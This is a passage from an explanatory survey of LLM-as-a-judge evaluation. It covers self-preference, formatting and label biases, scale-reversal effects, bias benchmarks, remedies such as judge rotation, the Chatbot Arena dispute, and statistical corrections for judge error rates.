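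The team concluded that its data could not show whether GPT-4 and Claude were biased toward their own answers. Both also rated some other models more highly than people did. The differences were small, and the data were limited. GPT-4's higher ratings of its own answers may also reflect real strengths that the human graders missed. A controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which is hard.

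The same difficulty appears in recent scores. In *CyclicJudge*, five models graded one another's MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. These are the results for three of the models:

| Judge | GPT-5.2's answers | Gemini 3 Flash's answers | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 8.20 | 6.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.71 | 9.88 | 7.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.49 | 8.68 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.81 | 8.98 | 8.39 |
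| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.91 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

GPT-5.2 was the only judge that ranked its own answers above Gemini's, which looks like self-preference. Claude ranked Gemini's answers above its own. Qwen ranked its own answers joint first, although the other four judges ranked them last. But Qwen gave all five models scores between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

Later researchers proposed two explanations for self-preference, one of which is that models recognise their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could pick out their own text more often than expected by chance. They then fine-tuned models to change this ability, and the better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured it.

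Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that familiar wording is enough to make a judge favour its own answers. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive token. Compared with people, judges gave higher ratings to low-perplexity answers, whether or not the judges had written them. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity, so it would favour them even without recognising them. If this is right, hiding the author's name won't remove the bias, and judges will also favour other models with similar wording.

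To tell whether a judge favours its own answers out of bias or because they are better, researchers need an independent measure of quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract a trusted "gold" score from the score that a judge gives its own answer. A judge that scores its own answers 0.5 points above the gold score, and other models' answers 0.4 points above it, is mostly lenient rather than partial to itself. This method depends on accurate gold scores. *Judging the Judges* instead had several models answer the same questions with matched instructions on depth and style, but the paper acknowledges that one model may still have written better answers.

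In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found no strong correlation between a judge's capability and its preference for its own outputs.

Preference leakage is a less visible form of the problem. Developers often train a smaller model on answers written by a larger one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favoured such "student" models if the judge had written the training answers itself, or was a descendant, an ancestor or a member of the same family as the model that had. An early example is Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations and then graded by GPT-4 on MT-Bench. An evaluator can easily avoid having a model grade itself, but leakage is harder to rule out because many developers do not disclose which models' answers they trained on.

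### Formatting

Many chat models write in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. *Judging the Judges* used 50 pairs of answers to test whether this formatting affects verdicts. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in Markdown and the other in plain prose, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose Markdown.

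| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

For most of these judges, this was the largest bias the study measured. It could easily determine which of two good models wins a comparison when they format their answers differently.

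The preference for Markdown could be a matter of taste rather than bias, since headings and separate lines can make a mathematical solution easier to follow, and the preference is much weaker for creative writing. As a check, two people chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. This suggests that these judges favour Markdown much more than readers do. However, one of the two people was the paper's author, they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, and 60 choices leave a margin of error of at least 12 points.

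The paper recommends either converting all answers to the same format before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Converting the answers is safer if layout is irrelevant to the task, but if people will read them on a screen, it may remove something they care about.

### Labels that change verdicts

A judge may also respond to information unrelated to an answer's content. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added invented labels after each answer, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." They had six judges compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time but the texts and their order unchanged.

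They measured how much more often a judge chose the first text when it had the more favourable label. If a judge chose it 80% of the time with the label "recently (in 2025)" and 9% of the time with "a long time ago (in 1950)", the shift would be 71 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the creative texts did shift by that much:

| Judge | Recent over old | Educated over uneducated author | Human over language model |
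|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 19 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 74 | 25 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 65 | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 46 | 11 |

Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity produced only small shifts, with no consistent direction.

The judges also had to give a brief reason for each choice, and on the creative texts they rarely mentioned the labels. The highest rate was 13%, for Qwen3 on education, and no other rate for these three labels was above 6.5%. On the factual questions, Qwen3 and Gemma mentioned education in 76% and 58% of their reasons, while the other four judges rarely did. Mentioning a label does not prove that it influenced the choice. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the factual questions, but its choices hardly changed when the labels did.

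One original argument for judges was that they explain their verdicts. These results suggest that someone who reads the explanations would miss most of the influence of such labels. To find it, an evaluator has to change the label and run the judge again.

Labels also affect scores when a judge sees only one answer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, with and without such labels. When they added that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful, the average score from Llama 3.1 8B fell by 1.56 points. Saying that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point. Unfavourable labels reduced the scores of all seven judges, by an average of 0.94 points for Qwen3 14B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1.

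The only favourable cue that clearly worked on Llama was a sentence stating that the response had "been carefully revised and professionally refined", which raised Llama's scores by about 0.8 points. A developer could train a model to end every answer with that sentence.

### The direction of the rating scale

Most rating scales give the best answers the highest number. If the instructions say that 1 means excellent and 5 means poor, a judge that follows them should reach the same verdicts with different numbers. Kim and colleagues tested this on five sets of answers. To compare the two scales, they converted each reversed score:

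converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

On a scale from 1 to 5, a reversed score of 2 becomes 4. They then calculated how often the converted score matched the normal one, and subtracted this from how often the judge matched itself when they repeated the normal prompt:

scale effect = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

These are results for summaries of news articles:

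| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Scale effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Reversing the scale accounts for much more of Gemma's disagreement than of GPT-5.4's, because Gemma almost always repeats its own scores. Without the subtraction, the two judges would look equally robust. Across seven judges and five datasets, the effect of reversal was above zero in 34 of 35 cases. In 30 cases it exceeded the two points that Kim and colleagues allow for ordinary variation, and in 25 of these the 95% confidence interval was also entirely above zero.

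The effect was usually smallest for factual consistency, where the judge could check a summary's claims against the article. It was larger for coherence and relevance, which require an overall impression. For GPT-5.4, however, the effect was largest for factual consistency.

Reversing the scale can also change a ranking. On BiGGen-Bench, which has a separate rubric for each item, two of the seven judges ranked a different model first after the reversal. Kim and colleagues propose running the judge once with each scale, converting the reversed scores back to the normal scale, and averaging the two. This brought the scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though most of the gains were small. Averaging any two runs reduces random error and makes ties less common, so reversing the scale may not explain all of the improvement.

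### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Studies of single biases use different judges and measures, so it is hard to tell which bias is worst. JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark from Zhou and colleagues, covers twelve:

| Group | Biases |
|---|---|
| Surface features of the answer | Length, citations, formatting, confident tone, flattery or agreement with the user, emotional tone, specific-looking details |
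| Context | A claim that most people prefer one answer, a phrase that makes the second answer look like a correction of the first |
| Presentation | Position |
| Identity | Gender, race |

The items start from pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. For the surface features, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. For example, the worse answer might claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 and cite an impressive-sounding book. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the new pair, and the researchers discarded it if Gemini no longer preferred the better answer. This guards against rewrites that change the quality of the answers, but it probably also removes cases in which the feature biased Gemini's own choice. The benchmark may therefore understate the biases of similar judges.

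For each judge, they calculated a bias sensitivity rate:

rate = verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before the change

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and then gets eight of those wrong, its rate is 10%. The researchers tested 18 judges on about 4,500 items, or on about 3,000 for the seven that score each answer separately and so cannot show position bias. These are selected rates in percent:

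| Judge | Length | Formatting | Citations | Majority claim | Position | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 19.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 42.4 |

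The stronger models are much less affected by citations and position than GPT-3.5 is, but formatting, length and claims about majority opinion still affect them. Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge, did worst of all 18 judges, so special training does not by itself make a judge more robust. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness either. Two judges built on Llama 3.1 8B were both about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but their rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

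The rate has no baseline for random inconsistency, so it overstates the bias of good judges. After the changes, Claude got 384 verdicts wrong that it had previously got right, and 291 right that it had previously got wrong, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 got 1,087 newly wrong and 118 newly right, an imbalance far too large to be noise, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

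The results for gender and race need particular care. The researchers put a sentence such as "I am a woman" before the better answer and left the other answer unchanged. They did not test an equally irrelevant sentence about something else, so a judge may have marked an answer down because the added sentence was out of place rather than because it mentioned gender or race. Marioriyad and colleagues labelled both answers and found no consistent preference.

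### Searching for unknown biases

All these tests start with a bias that someone has already thought of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for others. Their system starts with seven known biases and repeats these steps up to four times:

1. A large "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer in each test pair so that it appeals to one of the known biases.
2. The judge compares each pair and explains its choice. When it chooses the wrong answer, it has to explain its reasoning further.
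3. The teacher reads these explanations, suggests new biases that might lie behind them, and merges any that are similar.
4. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a second dataset to appeal to each new bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the system adds the bias to its list.

The system found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat the source word for word. Appealing to these biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 41.7% to 52.5%.

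The paper probably counts too many biases. It counted any feature that increased errors at all, so some harmless features will have passed by chance. Length also explains more than the paper suggests. In a check on another dataset, the rewritten answers raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting them to their original length brought it down to 27.9%. Cutting an answer can also damage it, so this doesn't prove that length caused the whole difference, but the evidence for the other biases is much weaker once length is equal.

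Lai and colleagues also used the system to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. They kept only items on which another judge, Qwen3-32B, chose the wrong answer in both orders. GPT-4o got 74.7% of these items wrong, worse than guessing, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 got 20.4% wrong. High error rates are partly a result of this selection, so they do not show how often GPT-4o would be wrong on ordinary answers. The test is more useful for comparing judges with one another.

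### Traces of bias inside a judge

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Xu and colleagues looked for signs of bias in the activations of three open models. They took answers whose score changed by at least two points when they added a cue, and compared the activations with and without the cue. Within each type of bias, the differences pointed in a similar direction, and the directions for different types became easier to tell apart in later layers.

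To test whether these directions affect the scores, they changed the activations and left the text alone. When they added the direction for a bias to the activations for an ordinary answer, the judge scored it as if the cue were there. When they subtracted the direction from the activations for an answer with the cue, the score returned almost to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the directions can control the scores, though other mechanisms in the judge may also produce the same bias.

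The activations also let a simple statistical model predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks it had not trained on, the model achieved an AUC of 0.82, which means that, given a random case with a lowered score and a random case with a fair one, it assigned the higher risk to the lowered one 82% of the time. A language model that saw only the text achieved about 0.63, and guessing would give 0.5. An evaluator could use these predictions to send doubtful cases to a person, but only with an open judge, because companies don't provide the activations of their commercial models.

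### How well the remedies work

*Judging the Judges*, from April 2026, compared nine strategies. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and the percentage that matched the correct answers on LLMBar. "Reasoning" means the judge analyses the answers step by step before it decides. "Combined" adds a rubric with five criteria to the reasoning and scores the answers in both orders.

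| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Both orders | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Both orders | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
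| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Gemini Flash with the combined strategy had the best result on MT-Bench. It cost about $0.001 per comparison, compared with about $0.015 for Claude. No strategy made a clear difference for Gemini Pro or GPT-4o.

Ties explain part of the pattern. People declared a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons, while most judges with the plain prompt did so in 3% or 4%. Scoring both orders produces more ties, which can bring the verdicts closer to people's. LLMBar has no ties, so the same strategy lowers scores there. Step-by-step reasoning is the safest choice in this table because it never lowered a score on either benchmark.

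A judge's agreement with people can improve while a bias remains. Reasoning reduced Claude's net preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still large. It also gave GPT-4o a preference for padded answers that it did not have with the plain prompt. An evaluator who adds a remedy for one bias should therefore retest for the others.

A panel such as HELM's keeps any bias its members share. Averaging the verdicts of the five judges in the table would still leave a net preference of 0.53 for Markdown.

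Panels also require many judgments, because every judge has to grade every answer. *CyclicJudge* rotates the judges so that each answer needs only one judgment. If a model writes five answers to each question, the first judge grades the first answer, the second judge grades the second, and so on. Each judge grades equally often, so the judges' average differences from the panel in leniency or strictness towards the model cancel out.

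The paper calculates how much a model's average score would vary by chance. With 80 questions and five judgments for each, there are 400 judgments. Leaving out the variation due to the choice of questions, the formulas are:

random judge for each answer: (V_answer + V_judge + V_rest) / 400

all five judges on one answer per question: (5 × V_answer + V_rest) / 400

rotation: (V_answer + V_rest) / 400

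V_answer is the variance between a model's answers to the same question, V_judge is the variance between the judges' average scores for the model, and V_rest is the remaining variance. For Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, the values are 0.238, 0.503 and 1.130. The formulas give a score variance of 0.0047 for random judges, 0.0058 for all five judges and 0.0034 for rotation. If a single judge grades everything, V_judge does not shrink, and the score is typically off by √0.503, or about 0.7 points on the ten-point scale.

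In repeated samples from the data, the top model differed from the full panel's choice this often:

| Method | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51.3% |
| Random judge for each answer | 32.8% |
| All five judges on each answer | 27.2% |
| Rotation | 20.0% |

Rotation is the best way to allocate a fixed number of judgments in this comparison. But the paper measures success by closeness to the average of the same five judges, so the result does not measure biases they share. On a second benchmark, which simulates mental-health conversations, every method that used several judges picked the panel's top model each time.

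A developer with access to a judge's weights can also train it to resist biases. Zhou and colleagues generated wrong answers with attractive surface features and rewarded the judge for choosing the right answer anyway. This lowered the bias sensitivity rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without these examples lowered it to 20.7%. On four general tests of judging, the judge trained with the examples scored between 0.7 and 3.7 points lower than the judge trained without them. Lai and colleagues trained two judges on answers that appealed to the biases their system had found, which lowered the error rate on a general test by only about one point compared with no training.

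The trained Qwen judge, which showed the larger improvement, was right on 72.1% of the original pairs but on 77.4% of those with an added bias. A judge that ignored the irrelevant features should do about equally well on both. The filter may have made the altered pairs easier, but the judge may also have learned to mark down confident or well-formatted answers, because the worse answer usually has these features in both the training data and the test. Testing the judge on pairs in which the better answer has them would show whether it did.

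## What agreement with people shows and how to correct for judge error

Developers usually justify using a judge by showing that it agrees with people. Agreement can be measured in several ways, and a judge can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Items, chance and rankings

Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, list accuracy, correlation coefficients and Cohen's kappa as the usual ways to compare judges with people. The simplest figure is the share of items on which the two give the same verdict. It depends heavily on how common each verdict is. Suppose that people accept 80 of 100 answers as correct and reject 20:

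| | Accepts of the 80 good answers | Accepts of the 20 bad answers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0 |
| Judge Y | 68 | 8 | 80% | 0.42 |

Judge X accepts everything, so its verdicts contain no information. Kappa shows the difference because it subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

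Judge Y accepts 76 answers in total. If its verdicts were unrelated to people's, it and people would both accept 0.80 × 0.76 = 61% of the answers and both reject 0.20 × 0.24 = 5%. Chance agreement is therefore about 66%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.42.

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models and ignores individual items. The most common version, Spearman's, uses the difference d between a model's places in the two rankings:

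rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose people rank 20 models, and a judge puts 17 of them in the same place but reverses the top three. The rank differences for those three are 2, 0 and 2, so Σd² is 8 and Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 48/7,980 = 0.994. The correlation on the top three alone is −1, and anyone who used this judge to find the best model would pick the one that people ranked third.

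A high correlation therefore mostly shows that a judge can separate strong models from weak ones. A correlation of 0.98 across 38 models, as AlpacaEval has, can still occur when a typical model is ranked about two places off.

Chance also makes it hard to rank the top models. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) reports a gap of 50 rating points between the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena. By Arena's formula, the first model would beat the tenth only 57% of the time. If the ten models were evenly spaced, each would beat the next 50.8% of the time. Even a perfect judge would need about 15,000 prompts to confirm that lead.

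### What voters reward

The people in these comparisons have biases too. Dekoninck and colleagues measured them by adding terms to the rating formula:

rating in one comparison = the model's base rating + Σ (coefficient × feature of the answer)

The coefficients are the same for all models, so they describe the grader's preferences. The researchers fitted them to human votes from Chatbot Arena and to judges' verdicts from WildBench. These are the average effects in rating points:

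| Feature | Human voters | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 41 | 48 |
| Position in the comparison | 3 | 38 |
| Readability | 11 | −4 |
| Formality | −15 | −4 |

Length affects voters' choices almost as much as judges', and its effect is nearly as large as the gap between first and tenth place. Position affects only judges' choices. Voters favour readable, informal text, while judges seem to score readable text slightly lower.

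The two columns come from different prompts, so small differences between them mean little. This regression, like AlpacaEval's, can't separate padding from useful content, and a preference for readable text is hardly a fault. But the table shows that agreeing with voters is a different goal from judging quality. A judge that ignored length would agree with Arena's voters less often.

### The charges against Chatbot Arena

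*The Leaderboard Illusion* instead questions how Arena's organisers ran the ranking. It analyses two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025.

The most serious charge is that a few large developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each did with voters, and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

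Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 models have the same true rating and chance typically moves each measured rating by 10 points, the highest of the 27 will be about 20 points too high on average.

The other charges concern data. Arena showed some models to voters far more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, ten times the maximum for the non-profit developer Allen AI. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena had also stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Bradley-Terry ratings are less reliable for such models because their votes come from comparisons with older opponents on older prompts.

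Arena data is valuable because developers can train on it. In one experiment, researchers raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought Arena was showing them too rarely. They disclose this in the paper. They asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time, and to return to its earlier rule of showing a pair of models more often when their order was uncertain.

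Arena told the news site TechCrunch in 2025 that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that it was not treating one company unfairly if another chose to run more tests. Its organisers also disputed some of the paper's figures and saw no sense in publishing scores for models that nobody could use.

This reply answers part of the charge, because if Arena rates the released version on new votes, the part of its private score that came from luck disappears. The developer still benefits from picking the version that voters like best. That benefit is legitimate if the ranking is meant to measure popularity with voters, but it misleads people who read the ranking as a measure of general ability.

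The dispute matters for judges because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both used Arena's ranking as evidence that their judges work. If private testing had inflated some models' ratings, a judge that correctly ranked those models lower would have agreed less with Arena and so seemed less accurate. Training on Arena data is harder to detect because it can raise a model's Arena rating and its Arena-Hard score together. The correlation between the two would stay high even if the model had not improved at anything else.

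### Questions with a correct answer

Preference is the wrong standard when one answer is right and the other is wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues built JudgeBench in 2024 to test judges on such cases. They took difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, had one model answer each question several times, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The two answers have a similar style, so a judge gains little by favoring length or formatting. GPT-4o, then a popular judge, did only slightly better than guessing. Current models can solve much harder questions, so that result is weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. But it shows that a judge in 2024 could agree well with voters and still be nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on hard questions.

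Silva and colleagues tried to reduce judge error by having several models score a judge's verdict and its reasoning, then discarding verdicts that scored below a threshold. Precision on JudgeBench rose by more than 15%. The gain applies only to the remaining verdicts, so an evaluator still needs another way to grade the discarded items, which are probably the hardest.

A reference answer helps a judge less when many answers are acceptable. In 2024, Lyu, Wang and colleagues tested judges on a wide range of instructions, with and without an answer written by a person. Including the human answer raised agreement with human graders by up to 3.2%. The team built HREF, a benchmark of 4,258 items in 11 categories, around this method. Each category is graded with whichever method proved most reliable for it.

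### Research proposals that nobody can check yet

Judging research ideas is harder still, because the outcome may take years to appear. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

They started with 93 proposals written by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. The same model then wrote 135 new proposals from a final set of 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. After scoring alone, they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

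Before these discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% for judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. To get clearer cases, the team kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and allowed no proposal to appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs.

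Baig and colleagues estimate that people agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team compared a score for each from researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the person who set the label. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest model scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing and the ranking of the models means very little. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

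Two familiar weaknesses explain some of the errors. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Examples of the researchers' past choices helped some models, but the models often used them to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked.

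Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging research proposals, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for agents, which test longer tasks with software tools.

The comparison with people is imperfect because the researchers could talk to a colleague before settling on a score, and the models could not. The 77% also comes from cases chosen for being clear. On the full set, before discussion, the researchers hardly agreed more than chance. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work, so a model that disagrees with the label may sometimes be right, and TASTE cannot detect this.

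### Correcting a judge with known error rates

When people can establish which answers are correct, an evaluator can measure a judge's errors and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It needs two rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.
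- Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.

Suppose model A gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The judge accepts 570 of the 600 correct answers. It also accepts 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so the observed rate is 650 out of 1,000, or 65%. In general:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

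Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

An evaluator knows the observed rate and wants the true one, so the last step is to solve for it:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Now suppose that model B writes more convincing wrong answers, and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.70:

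| | Observed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Calculation | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.75 | 60% |
| Model B | 68% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.38 / 0.65 | 58.5% |

B leads by three points on the judge's verdicts, but A is actually better.

The order can reverse only because the judge's error rates differ between the models. If the judge accepted 95% of correct answers and rejected 80% of incorrect ones for both models, every true gap would shrink to 75% of its size and the order would stay the same, apart from chance. The individual scores would still be wrong. The judge would overrate every model whose true rate is below 80%, because mistaken acceptances outnumber mistaken rejections there, and underrate every model above 80%, where the opposite holds.

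The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The judge then accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about how many answers are correct.

### What the human-labelled sample costs in precision

In practice, nobody knows the two rates in advance. An evaluator has to draw a sample of answers, have people label them, run the judge on the same answers, and count its mistakes. Lee and colleagues call this the calibration set. Its own sampling error adds to the uncertainty of the result:

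variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n judged answers, t the corrected rate, s₁ the sensitivity and s₀ the specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ correct answers and m₀ wrong ones. Each term inside the brackets is the uncertainty from one of the three measured rates. The division at the end magnifies all three terms, more so for a weak judge.

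Suppose that people label 200 random answers from each model, in addition to the 1,000 that only the judge grades. A's corrected rate is then 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.9 points, and B's is 58.5%, with a margin of 8.5. The difference is 1.5 points, with a margin of about 11. The correction has removed B's false lead, but the margin is too wide to conclude that A is better.

The raw rate for A has a narrower margin, only 3 points, but that margin describes uncertainty in the rate of the judge's verdicts rather than in the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, also with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers, the usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

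Judging more answers would reduce A's margin of error, but never below 5.6 points, because there are only 200 human labels.

The evaluator can use the labels more efficiently by choosing how many correct and wrong answers to include. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and then aiming for this ratio:

wrong / correct ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − s₀) / (1 − s₁))

For model A, this gives roughly equal numbers. For a model with an observed rate of 90% and the same judge, it gives about 22 wrong answers for every 100 correct ones, because wrong answers are then a small share of the total. The evaluator needs a way to find answers of each kind before people label them, which isn't always possible.

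Another option is to drop the judge and report only what people said about the 200 answers. For A, this gives a margin of 6.8 points, slightly narrower than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can grade unlimited answers, both must be at least about 0.85 for the judge to help. At that level it helps only with models whose true rate is close to 50%, while more accurate judges help over a wider range of true rates.

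None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval comparisons, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini met it. An evaluator who already has a few hundred human labels should therefore check whether the judge adds anything to them.

They also applied the correction to the Arena win rates of six models from 2023, using a tenth of the human votes to measure the judge's error rates. The correction brought the average error of the win rates close to zero, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide to separate models of similar quality.

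### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same ingredients more directly. The evaluator takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's rate on the test answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

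If the judge accepts 65% of A's answers overall, and people accept 60% of the labelled sample where the judge accepts 65%, the estimate is 65 + (60 − 65) = 60%. The human labels now only have to measure the judge's average error, which varies less from answer to answer than correctness does if the judge is reasonably good. For model A, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
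|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 answers | 65% | ±3.0 points |
| People alone, 200 answers | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Error-rate correction, both sets | 60% | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, both sets | 60% | ±5.4 points |

Prediction-powered inference does best here because the labelled answers are a random sample of A's own. If an evaluator reuses an old sample for a new model, the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the new model has a true rate of 30% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same as for A. The judge accepts 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 42.5% of its answers. Subtracting the old difference of 5 points gives 37.5%, which is 7.5 points too high because this model gives more wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake. The error-rate correction gives the true rate, (0.425 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 30%.

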